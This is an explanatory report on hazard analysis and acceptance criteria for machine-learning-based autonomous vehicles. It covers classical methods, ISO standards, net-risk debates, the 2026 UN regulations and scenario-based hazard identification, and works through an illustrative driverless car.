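# Hazard analysis for AI-based autonomous systems and the evidence for calling them acceptably safe

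## What hazard analysis does and what machine learning changes

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out, before a system goes into use, how it could injure someone and what the design must do to prevent that. Engineers developed most of the methods for weapons, aircraft and chemical plants in the mid-twentieth century, and now apply them to cars, robots and software agents that rely on machine learning. In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and the methods need to change for systems that learn this way.

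Consider a driverless car, with nobody behind the wheel, that works on city streets at up to 50 km/h and must brake for pedestrians. At 50 km/h it travels 13.9 metres per second. If it takes half a second to register a person and begin firm braking, then slows at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 21 metres. It would therefore stop before reaching a pedestrian it registers 30 metres ahead, but if it registers the pedestrian only 15 metres ahead, it would hit them at about 32 km/h. These figures, like all later ones for this car, are illustrative.

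Harm is physical injury or damage to someone's health. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some plausible surroundings. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives a similar definition in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026): a state in which a loss can occur under some conditions. For example, a self-driving car not braking with a pedestrian in its path is a hazard, but it may not lead to a collision, since the pedestrian may jump clear. A cause is whatever brings the car into that state. One hazard usually has many causes, such as a dead camera, a detector that misses a dark coat, or a braking command that arrives late.

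The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines risk for road vehicles as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) points out that car makers normally also consider controllability, which is how far someone could still avert the harm once the hazard has arisen. Suppose that pedestrians step into a car's path 1,000 times a year, that the car fails to brake in time once in 10,000 encounters, and that one failure in five causes an injury. That gives 1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/5, or 0.02 injuries per car per year. A second brake, triggered by radar, that catches nine in ten of these failures would reduce the figure to 0.002. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place, and hazard analysis cannot determine whether it is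 low enough.

### Four methods and the safety case

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), as UK Ministry of Defence guidance describes it, a team takes a full description of a process and uses guidewords such as "no", "more" and "late" to ask how each part could deviate from the design intent. The team works back from each deviation to its causes and forward to its consequences. HAZOP began at the British chemical company ICI in the early 1960s. According to C&I's *Safety first* (2016), three people there met three days a week for four months to study the design of a phenol plant.

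In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace how each failure affects the whole system. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* places the method's origin in the US military of the 1940s, with a first formal document in 1949, but Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors disagree about both the year and the inventor.

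To build a fault tree, engineers put one unwanted event at the top and trace it down through AND and OR gates to combinations of causes, often with probabilities attached. Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived the technique in 1962, and its first success came on the Minuteman nuclear missile, according to Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the newest of the four and also works downward from the losses people want to prevent. It grew out of Leveson's view that safety is more a problem of control than of failure. The analyst draws a diagram of what controls what, looks for commands that would be unsafe, and asks what could cause them.

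The results go into a safety case, which *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. For the example car, analyses, design records and test results would have to support a claim about pedestrian safety on particular streets and at particular speeds.

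### Where the learned parts sit

McDermid and colleagues at the University of York model an autonomous system as a loop of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. In the example car, the sense step uses cameras and radar, which deliver pixels and echoes. The understand step turns these into a more abstract description, such as a pedestrian 24 metres ahead walking from left to right. Measured and derived properties together form the car's world model. The decide step uses that model to choose between braking, steering and carrying on, and the act step applies the brakes or turns the wheels. The loop then starts again with the pedestrian in a new position.

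Any part of this loop after the sensors can use conventional components, learned ones or both. The example car has two learned components, both in the understand step. One detects pedestrians in camera images, and the other predicts where they will walk. The planner, which decides when to brake, is conventional code. A maker could instead train one network to turn pixels directly into brake commands, but analysts would then be much less able to check the world model for errors.

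The planner has no second source to check the world model against, so it has to treat the model as true, as Molloy and McDermid stress. If the model omits a pedestrian, the car will drive on even when its planning code is flawless. The York group therefore analyses errors in the world model, such as missing a woman at the kerb, separately from decisions that would be dangerous even if the world model were perfect. An example of such a decision is driving on after correctly detecting her, because a planning rule assumes that people at a kerb will wait.

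### Assumptions that no longer hold

The classical methods rest on assumptions that worked well enough for pumps, relays and engines, but several of these assumptions fail at least partly for the example car.

A HAZOP team looks for deviations from the design intent, which presupposes that somebody wrote the intent down. Engineers can specify that the car as a whole must brake for pedestrians, but they cannot write a similar specification for the detector, because nobody knows how to state in rules which arrangements of pixels make up a pedestrian. Developers train the network on labelled examples instead. The choice of training images then settles whether a man with a mattress over his head or a child in a toy car counts as a pedestrian, possibly without anyone noticing. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between an engineer's understanding of the task and the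 features on which a learned component's output depends in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of an April 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany.

Harm can also occur when no part has failed. If the cable to the front camera works loose and the car drives on without a picture, that is a fault, and car makers have a standard for faults, ISO 26262. But the detector can also miss a pedestrian because low sun behind her washes out her outline, even though the cable is sound, the camera is within tolerance and the software runs as released. The hazard is the same in both cases. According to BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety concept phase*, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour but not nominal performance. ISO says the standard assumes that the intended functionality is safe.

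A newer standard, ISO 21448 ("Safety of the intended functionality"), covers what that assumption leaves out. It deals with functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in what the system can do that cause danger even though no part has broken. The low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. The standard covers insufficiencies of both specification and performance. The example car has an insufficient specification if its requirements never mention people lying in the road, and insufficient performance if the requirements do mention them but the detector cannot pick them out in heavy rain.

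ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, which are flaws built into every copy of a product. It treats the two separately because they need different remedies. A loose cable needs a better connector or a self-test, whereas a detector that fails in low sun needs another kind of sensor, different training data, or a rule that keeps the car off certain streets at certain hours.

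Accidents happened without any component failing before machine learning was used. Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, where the reactor burst even though the pressure relief valves and automatic protection system worked as designed. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Molloy and McDermid note that in the seconds before impact, the car's software repeatedly changed how it classified her and discarded her movement history each time, as it was programmed to do. As a result, it predicted at one point that she would move along the left-turn lanes rather than across the road.

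The example car's surroundings are also too varied to list in full. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without human control for decades, and McDermid and colleagues count it among the autonomous systems with good safety records. But physical barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls the other trains, while a city street has neither safeguard. The team that studied the phenol plant could go through it pipe by pipe, but nobody can list everything that might appear in front of the car, such as a child chasing a ball, a man on stilts or a carnival. Troubitsyna and colleagues accept that "unknown unknowns" will always remain for systems in the real world.

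The example car has no driver to recover the situation. It is at Level 4 on the usual 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, so it must handle its own failures within its operational design domain (ODD), the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and steps in, so an analyst can count to some extent on the driver to spot the pedestrian and brake. The Level 4 car might instead stop at the roadside, but it must first detect that something is wrong. If the pedestrian is missing from its world model, it has no sign of a problem. Drivers are imperfect safeguards, though. McDermid and colleagues think shared control may carry more risk than Level 4, because people find it hard to supervise automation and to take over from it.

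Machine learning also changes the pattern of errors. An engineer can take a valve's failure rate from tests or service records and put it into a fault tree. Boeing's engineers knew that such rates vary with stress, for example that an aircraft engine fails more often at full power than at idle, but they also knew which stresses to look at. A detector's errors depend on what is in the picture, in ways that nobody can fully list beforehand. In one image that Molloy and McDermid reproduce, a detector misses a person half hidden behind another and two more behind trees. Such misses tend to persist. Suppose that the example detector misses 1% of pedestrians in any single frame. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. But ten frames from a third of a second of video show almost the same scene, and whatever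 hid the pedestrian in the first probably hides her in the tenth. The detector's confidence score is a poor warning, since learned models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in their training data.

Retraining also changes the system being analysed. A detector retrained to do better on cyclists at dusk may do worse on children in raincoats, and a reviewer can't find that change by looking for edited lines of code. With over-the-air updates, a car's behaviour may differ from one day to the next. This also weakens evidence from driving. Troubitsyna and colleagues discuss companies that build confidence by adding up miles without a crash, and note that the software may have changed over those miles. With every update, a car maker risks relying on outdated tests, as happened at Moerdijk, where the catalyst's composition had changed since the tests that showed it to be harmless and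 nobody repeated them.

### Supplement or disruption

Specialists disagree about how much of traditional hazard analysis still applies to autonomous systems. McDermid and colleagues hold that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes". In their view, engineers still derive requirements from hazards, search for single points of failure and carry out FMEAs, but they must add new methods for learned perception and decision-making.

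Troubitsyna and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that AI is "disruptive for safety engineering methods and practices", and call this widely accepted. Their best argument concerns fault models, the tested theories of how things go wrong. Hardware obeys physical laws and conventional software obeys logical ones, so engineers know what to control and where to test. No comparable theory exists for learned models, so passing tests is much weaker evidence that they are safe. The seminar report concludes that, for now, learned components belong only in functions whose failure people are prepared to accept, which would exclude pedestrian detection in a driverless car.

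The camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Two of the York authors, Radu Calinescu and Philippa Ryan Conmy, took part in the seminar, and another passage of its report is milder, stating that safety is a property of the whole system, so a learned component should not radically change how engineers analyse systems. Leveson also calls for a paradigm change, but traces the need to the arrival of computer control in the 1970s and would extend the old assumptions about accidents rather than discard them.

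The York view seems right for the car as a whole. A car that does not brake with a pedestrian in its path presents the same hazard whether its detector is learned or hand-written, and engineers can trace the causes by asking the same questions. The view is weaker for the detector itself. McDermid and colleagues admit that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs, which they could have worked out from a fault model. An engineer can work out what follows if the detector misses someone, but has no theory to predict when it will. Participants at Dagstuhl suggested guarding learned components with conventional ones as one way round this problem, as the radar brake does in the example car, but they noted that a simple guard loses much of the benefit of the learned component's ability to generalise.

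## What counts as acceptably safe

An acceptance criterion is the stated level or condition of risk at which a company may put a system into use. Teams should choose one before they look for hazards, because otherwise they can't tell which hazards need more work or when to stop. Each of the main criteria compares the example car with a different baseline: a version of itself with more safety equipment, the transport it replaces, the average driver, or a good driver.

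### The criteria a team can adopt

British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Whoever creates a risk has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. The radar brake in the earlier example cuts injuries from 0.02 to 0.002 per car per year, which prevents 0.09 injuries per car over five years. If society values preventing one injury at £50,000, the brake is worth £4,500 per car. The maker would have to fit the brake if it cost £1,000, but could probably refuse a £50,000 sensor that did the same job.

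ALARP requires a maker to keep reducing risk where reasonably practicable, even if its car is already safer than its rivals' cars. On its own, it would allow a very dangerous product if every remedy cost enough, so regulators usually combine it with a maximum allowed risk. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) notes that scales of tolerable risk often include a level at which a hazard passes only if its risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The rule is also hard to apply to a learned detector. Its developers can always buy another million training images, but they can't weigh the cost against the benefit because they don't know beforehand how many misses those images would prevent.

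French railways use a simpler test called GAMAB, the French initials for "generally at least as good as" (*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, 2023). A new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one. The test suits a metro line whose operator has decades of records on the old trains, but it suits the example car less well because its passengers might otherwise have driven, hailed a taxi or caught a bus. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that human-driven cars are far more dangerous than mass transit. Robotaxis that were only as safe as human drivers could therefore cause more deaths by drawing people off buses and trains.

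Positive risk balance takes human driving as the existing system. A German government ethics commission recommended it in 2017, and in its usual form it requires a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven vehicles. The public can understand it easily, but the result depends heavily on which vehicles count as comparable. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues for a baseline that fits the car's own operational design domain, and for counting injuries as well as deaths. It also mentions comparing the car only with unimpaired drivers, which can change the result. Suppose human drivers cause 12 deaths per billion miles, and drunk drivers cause a third of those deaths while driving 2% of the miles. Sober drivers then cause 8 deaths in 980 million miles, or about 8.2 per billion. A driverless car that causes 10 deaths per billion miles would be safer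 than the average human driver but more dangerous than the average sober one.

Outsiders also struggle to check a company's claim that it has met the criterion. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at the robotaxi company Waymo, note that public data such as the crash reports filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, don't include the number of miles driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

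The car industry's standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the standard for faults, calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This lets a regulator rule out one dangerous behaviour however good the car's average safety is. But the phrase sets no threshold, so a team must supply one. *Risk Management Core* (2023) uses acceptance criteria to define which level of risk is unreasonable. According to Koopman and Widen, makers tend to judge each hazard separately, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add the risks up. Fifty hazards that each cause 0.2 deaths per billion miles might all look tolerable, yet together they cause 10. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding them up, but whoever writes the safety case must define what total is acceptable.

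The competent and careful driver is a standard of conduct that courts already use in cases about human drivers. If a ball rolls out between two parked cars, a careful driver slows down before any child appears. A driverless car that holds 50 km/h until its detector registers the child falls short, even if it crashes less often than most people do. The standard also excludes drunk and reckless drivers from the comparison. However, nobody has a register of competent and careful drivers from which to calculate a crash rate. The standard also fits machine errors poorly. A learned detector may overlook a person standing in plain daylight, which a careful driver would hardly ever do, and a careful driver has no radar to see through fog.

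### What a better average can hide

Koopman accepts that driverless cars should not increase total harm, but in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* he calls this "table stakes, not the final word". He objects that an acceptable total can hide negligent driving and a transfer of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen set out this objection at length in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*.

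In a hypothetical city, human drivers cause 12 deaths per billion miles, 8 inside vehicles and 4 on foot. Driverless cars replace them and cause 10, 3 inside vehicles and 7 on foot. Total deaths have fallen by a sixth, but pedestrian deaths have risen by three-quarters, and many of those pedestrians never chose to ride in a driverless car. So far there is little real-world evidence that driverless cars shift risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by the San Francisco Fire Department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. They also note that the district has some of the busiest emergency services in the country, so the cluster may reflect where fire engines go most often.

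The evidence about negligence is more direct. One maker programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph and had to recall it. In another case, a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. A human driver who did either could not escape blame by pointing to a good record over the previous million miles, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat a company differently.

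Those who favour counting net lives saved reply that delay also causes deaths. In the imaginary city, two more people die per billion miles if the driverless cars are kept off the road, and their deaths matter as much as those of the extra pedestrians the cars would kill. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the best-known case for this view in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled what would happen if the US admitted driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, and compared this with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Early admission saved more lives in nearly every scenario, partly because the cars kept improving after they were introduced.

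The reply is sound if the death rate is known, but a company has to decide about deployment before it has driven enough to measure one (see "How much testing and driving proves"). Until then, the number of lives saved is a forecast, and Koopman notes that even a measured advantage may not last through the next software update. A team could reasonably require a net improvement and also limit the death rate for each exposed group and set a minimum standard of conduct. Anyone who wants such a limit should acknowledge that, in the imaginary city, the cars would have to wait until they killed no more than 4 pedestrians per billion miles, and that people the cars would have saved would die in the meantime.

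### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. They cover cars that drive themselves but may require a person to take over, and cars, like the one in the example, that never do. Their standard combines two of the criteria above. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) summarises the January draft as requiring a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

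The draft rules let makers choose the numerical threshold for acceptable safety. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, found general demands, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative performance requirements. Makers also decide how to represent the competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal for the accompanying guidance under which they may use data on a population of drivers, a list of expected behaviours, or both. The proposal does not rank these approaches, but makers must explain their choice. Two makers could therefore compare their systems with different model drivers on the same street, and the authority would have to judge whether each comparison was fair.

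Where the rules are specific is in what a maker must do and show. It needs a safety management system, meaning company procedures that govern safety from development through to use on the road, with regular independent audits. It must then submit a safety case showing that it has identified and reduced the hazards and that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. ("Building, challenging and maintaining the safety case" deals with the form of that argument.)

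The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the maker must show that its simulations are credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, tabled two weeks before the vote, that would require makers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For the example car, one limitation might be that the simulator blurs the camera picture in heavy rain but leaves the radar echoes unchanged. Authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests of their own.

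After approval, the maker must keep monitoring its cars, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its hazard analysis. The cars must carry a recorder for safety data. These requirements matter more than they would for a conventional car because the approval rests partly on predictions about situations nobody has tested.

The two instruments have different legal effects. The Global Technical Regulation went onto the UN's list once the forum had voted for it, but it is a template. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the underlying 1998 treaty, including the US, then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the regulation, and gives written notice if it finds that it can't. Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it. It belongs to a 1958 treaty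 whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise one another's approvals.

Regulation No. 185 can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said in June that entry into force would take roughly a month, which was wrong for this regulation.

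The guidance document is also unfinished. A text dated 13 November 2026 went to the forum's session that month, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption. Negotiators have begun a second phase of work. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan proposed that they consider whether cars need separate requirements when a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision. Investigators may be unable to find out why such a model caused a crash, which would limit the usefulness of the duty to investigate.

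### Britain, the United States and aviation

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain will also improve overall. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had earlier consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. The Act also creates the "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. In June 2025 the government said it would put the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027, with pilots earlier.

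In the US, makers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which mostly test features of conventional cars. NHTSA intervenes afterwards if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. It usually looks for a pattern of incidents, and Koopman and Widen note that it has not historically weighed a vehicle's net effect on safety. In May 2026 there was still no federal safety rule specific to automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). On 31 July NHTSA opened a year of consultation on new voluntary guidance, and the proposed topics include safety cases and safety management systems. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February, would widen the agency's powers and replace the state-by-state rules. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not write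 the UN text into its regulations. The maker of the example car would currently need permission from some states, but would not have to show the federal government a safety case or a target before launch.

American and European aviation regulators do set a number for large airliners, expecting any catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For software, instead of a probability, they require developers to trace each requirement through the code to a test. Developers cannot do this for a neural network, because no particular part of it corresponds to a particular requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance replaces this tracing with "learning assurance", which is evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the model performs on new inputs. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but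 not more autonomous ones, so it would not cover a learned detector that triggers the brakes without human supervision, as in the example car. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal specifications.

### A target for missed pedestrians

The road rules give no figure, so the example car's team has to derive one. All the numbers here are illustrative. The team sets an overall target of 6 deaths per billion miles, which is half the average driver's 12 and below the sober driver's 8.2. It allocates a fifth of this, 1.2 deaths per billion miles, to pedestrians the car fails to detect. The rest has to cover all other causes, such as collisions at junctions and crashes caused by braking when nothing is in the way.

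Next the team needs to know how often a miss could kill. It assumes one emergency conflict per 10,000 miles, meaning that a pedestrian enters the car's path and only prompt, firm braking will prevent a collision. This is much rarer than the everyday stepping into the road counted earlier, most of which calls for only gentle braking. A billion miles then contains 100,000 emergency conflicts. If one miss in ten kills the pedestrian, 1.2 deaths correspond to 12 misses, and 12 misses in 100,000 conflicts is 1.2 in 10,000. In general:

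allowed miss rate = (overall target × share allotted) ÷ (conflicts per mile × chance of death per miss)

The result moves in proportion to each assumption, as the table shows when one value changes and the others stay put.

| Assumption | Starting value | Changed value | Misses allowed per 10,000 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall target, deaths per billion miles | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| | | 12 | 2.4 |
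| Share allotted to missed pedestrians | 1/5 | 1/10 | 0.6 |
| | | 1/2 | 3.0 |
| Emergency conflicts | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 per 1,000 miles | 0.12 |
| | | 1 per 100,000 miles | 12 |
| Chance of death per miss | 10% | 30% | 0.4 |
| | | 5% | 2.4 |

The team chooses the target and the share, and can defend or revise them. The conflict rate and the chance of death are facts the team has to estimate, and errors in the two estimates multiply. If conflicts are ten times as common as estimated and the chance of death is three times as high, the car can miss at most 0.04 pedestrians in 10,000 conflicts and still meet the target. If conflicts are a tenth as common and the chance of death is half as high, it can miss 24, which is 600 times as many. The conflict rate needs particular care because the team can't take it from the car's own detection log, which would omit a pedestrian who jumped clear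 and whom the car never detected.

Koopman's objection also applies to averaging across the city. Suppose conflicts outside one school occur once per 1,000 miles. A car that exactly meets the target miss rate of 1.2 in 10,000 would cause 12 deaths per billion miles on that street from missed pedestrians alone, ten times the allotment, while its citywide death rate stayed on target. The team could require a lower miss rate there or make the car drive more slowly. If a limit of 30 km/h cut the chance of death per miss from 10% to 2%, the allowed miss rate outside the school would rise from 0.12 to 0.6 in 10,000, which is still half the citywide target.

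## Setting the operating limits and finding hazardous scenarios

The example car's target of 1.2 missed pedestrians in 10,000 emergency conflicts means little until the team says where and when the car will drive, because a detector that meets the target on dry afternoons may fail it in a downpour. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe SACE, the York group's method for this step, in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. The team first defines the operating domain, then writes down the scenarios that can arise in it, and then looks for those in which the system's own decision could hurt someone. McDermid and colleagues think that in surroundings as complex as a city street, a team can realistically identify hazards only one scenario at a time.

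### Limits the car can check

An operational design domain is useful only if both the engineers and the car can detect when a condition holds. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow. When the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot can't detect when it has left its domain. The example car's team avoids this problem by writing each limit next to the measurement that will be used to enforce it.

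| Condition | Limit | How the car checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped city streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less | Position on the map |
| Rain | No more than 10 mm an hour | Rain sensor on the windscreen |
| Snow and sleet | No precipitation below 3°C | Rain sensor and thermometer |
| Low sun | No driving towards the sun when it is up but lower than 10° | Clock, position and heading |
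| People | Adults, children, wheelchair users, people lying in the road | None |

Although the team can exclude snow from the car's operating limits, the car will still encounter children. The entry for people is therefore a list of what the car must cope with, and it needs the right level of detail. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a single entry for "people" can hide differences between children and adults that matter for safety. But if the team splits every entry finely, there will be too many combinations to analyse.

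A single limit for all situations can also be too strict for some of them. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of AI driving models, found that one overall limit on sensor noise was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios, and argues for a separate limit in each. The example car could probably tolerate more rain on an empty ring road than outside a school. But each added limit gives the car a more complicated boundary to recognise.

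### Entering, leaving and being caught outside

Sometimes a car can't measure a condition directly. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the car treats its wipers switching to rapid as a stand-in for the heaviest rain allowed. This is acceptable because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the limit. Sensors are also noisy and slow, so the limit needs a margin. The example car leaves service at 8 mm of rain an hour, although its domain allows 10. If it resumed at 7.9, it might switch in and out every few seconds during a shower, so it waits until the rain has stayed below 6 mm an hour for ten minutes.

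SACE also has the team examine every way of crossing the boundary. A system can be inside or outside its domain, and driving itself or not, which gives four states and twelve possible moves between them. Many of these moves assume that a person takes over, which can be slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily again. At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 500 metres in that time. For the example car, "not driving itself" means parked until staff arrive. The car should never go from being parked outside the domain to driving itself there, for example by setting off into snow after standing overnight.

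A car can also end up outside its operating limits without making an error, as when a flash flood covers the road. The team therefore needs a minimum risk strategy, a plan for what the car does until it is back within the limits or safely stopped. In a cloudburst, the example car slows to 20 km/h and heads for the nearest place where it can stop without blocking traffic. At that speed, it can stop in about 6 metres, even if the wet road limits its braking to 5 metres per second squared. Hawkins and colleagues use a similar restriction, called a reduced operating domain, for problems that occur within the limits. Their example is a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed to a safe place.

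### From the domain to hazardous scenarios

A scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes. To analyse a scenario, the team fixes a start and an end and lists the steps between them. The basic scenario for the example car starts when a pedestrian approaches the kerb ahead and ends when she is clear of the car's path or the car has passed. Some steps are questions the car must answer, such as whether anyone is about to enter the road. Others are decisions, in this case whether to brake, slow down, steer or carry on.

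At each decision, the team compares the actual surroundings with what the car perceives and considers where each option would lead. If a pedestrian is present but the car perceives an empty road, carrying on leads to a collision. If the road is empty but the car perceives a pedestrian, braking hard may cause a rear-end collision. The team then records each dangerous combination of scenario, state of the surroundings, and decision. One entry reads "the car is approaching a crossing, a pedestrian steps out, and the car holds its speed". Hawkins and colleagues leave the car's misperception out of the entry because it is only a possible cause, and the hazard stays on the list whatever the cause. The team analyses causes within perception separately (see "Analysing perception errors with HAZOP guidewords").

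Teams can generate scenarios systematically by combining the conditions in the operating domain with the car's driving behaviours. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) does this with a list of 21 behaviours. Combining those 21 with four kinds of light, four of weather, five road layouts and six kinds of road user gives 10,080 families of scenarios, and speed and distance can vary within each family. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, calls finding the right level of abstraction an open challenge.

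### The whole-vehicle analysis

ISO 26262 suggests brainstorming, checklists, FMEA and field studies for finding vehicle-level hazards. According to Hawkins, none of these has worked particularly well for autonomous driving, mainly because there are so many situations to consider, and most teams use HAZOP or STPA instead. The example car's team uses three HAZOP-style prompts. Omission means the car fails to do something it should, commission means it does something it should not, and incorrect means it does the right thing wrongly, for instance too late or too weakly. The team applies each prompt to the car's visible behaviour before considering which component is at fault. In the rows with a woman, she steps out 25 metres ahead of the car, which is travelling at 50 km/h.

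| Prompt | What the car does | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Does not brake | Woman steps out | Hits her at 50 km/h |
| Commission | Brakes hard for nothing | Van follows closely | Van runs into the car |
| Commission | Moves off from a standstill | Child crouches at the front bumper | Runs the child over |
| Incorrect | Brakes one second late | Woman steps out | Hits her at about 42 km/h |
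| Incorrect | Brakes at half strength | Woman steps out | Hits her at about 29 km/h |

Prompt, firm braking would have stopped the car about 4 metres short of her. A test that recorded only whether the car braked would have passed it in both of the "incorrect" rows. The prompts help only with the actions and situations the team lists, so a team that thinks only about moving traffic will not write the row about the child.

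### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, the team next rates each hazardous event, which is a hazard in a particular driving situation. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in that situation, not how often it fails there. Controllability runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains how the sum of the three numbers determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strict the safety requirements are. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and the maximum of 10 gives D.

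Suppose a fault stops a car with driver assistance from braking for a pedestrian. The injury could be fatal (S3) and the situation arises constantly in city driving (E4), but an attentive driver would usually brake (C1). These ratings add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 and the same fault is rated ASIL D. Parts carried over from an older model, such as the brakes, may inherit this higher rating, and *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) notes that engineers would have to analyse them again.

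The higher rating is reasonable, but if nearly every event scores C3, the scale no longer separates one hazard from another. Other people might still avert the harm, as when a pedestrian jumps clear, but a manufacturer that lowered the rating for this reason would be making the pedestrian responsible for its car's error. The rating could instead count the system's own ability to avoid the hazard, as the definition in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) does. This risks circularity, because the rating is supposed to determine how far anyone may rely on the system.

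Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose two measures to replace the driver's reaction. The first, transferability, is how reliably the car can switch to a fallback and reach a safe state in the time available. They want manufacturers to report the fallback the car was designed to have separately from what it can achieve in a given scene, since a plan to stop on the hard shoulder can't work if the shoulder is blocked. The second, predictability, is how well people nearby can anticipate the car's next move. Transferability would improve the analysis of a dead camera, which the car can detect. It adds much less to the analysis of the pedestrian missing from the world model, because nothing triggers the switch to a fallback.

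### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, sorts scenarios by whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Area 1 is known and safe, area 2 known and hazardous, area 3 unknown and hazardous, and area 4 unknown and safe. A pedestrian crossing in clear daylight belongs in area 1 once tests show that the car stops. The team tries to shrink areas 2 and 3. It can move a scenario out of area 2 by changing the system or by restricting when or where the system operates, as the example car's limit on low sun does. The standard's third remedy, handing control to a person, is not possible in a car without a driver.

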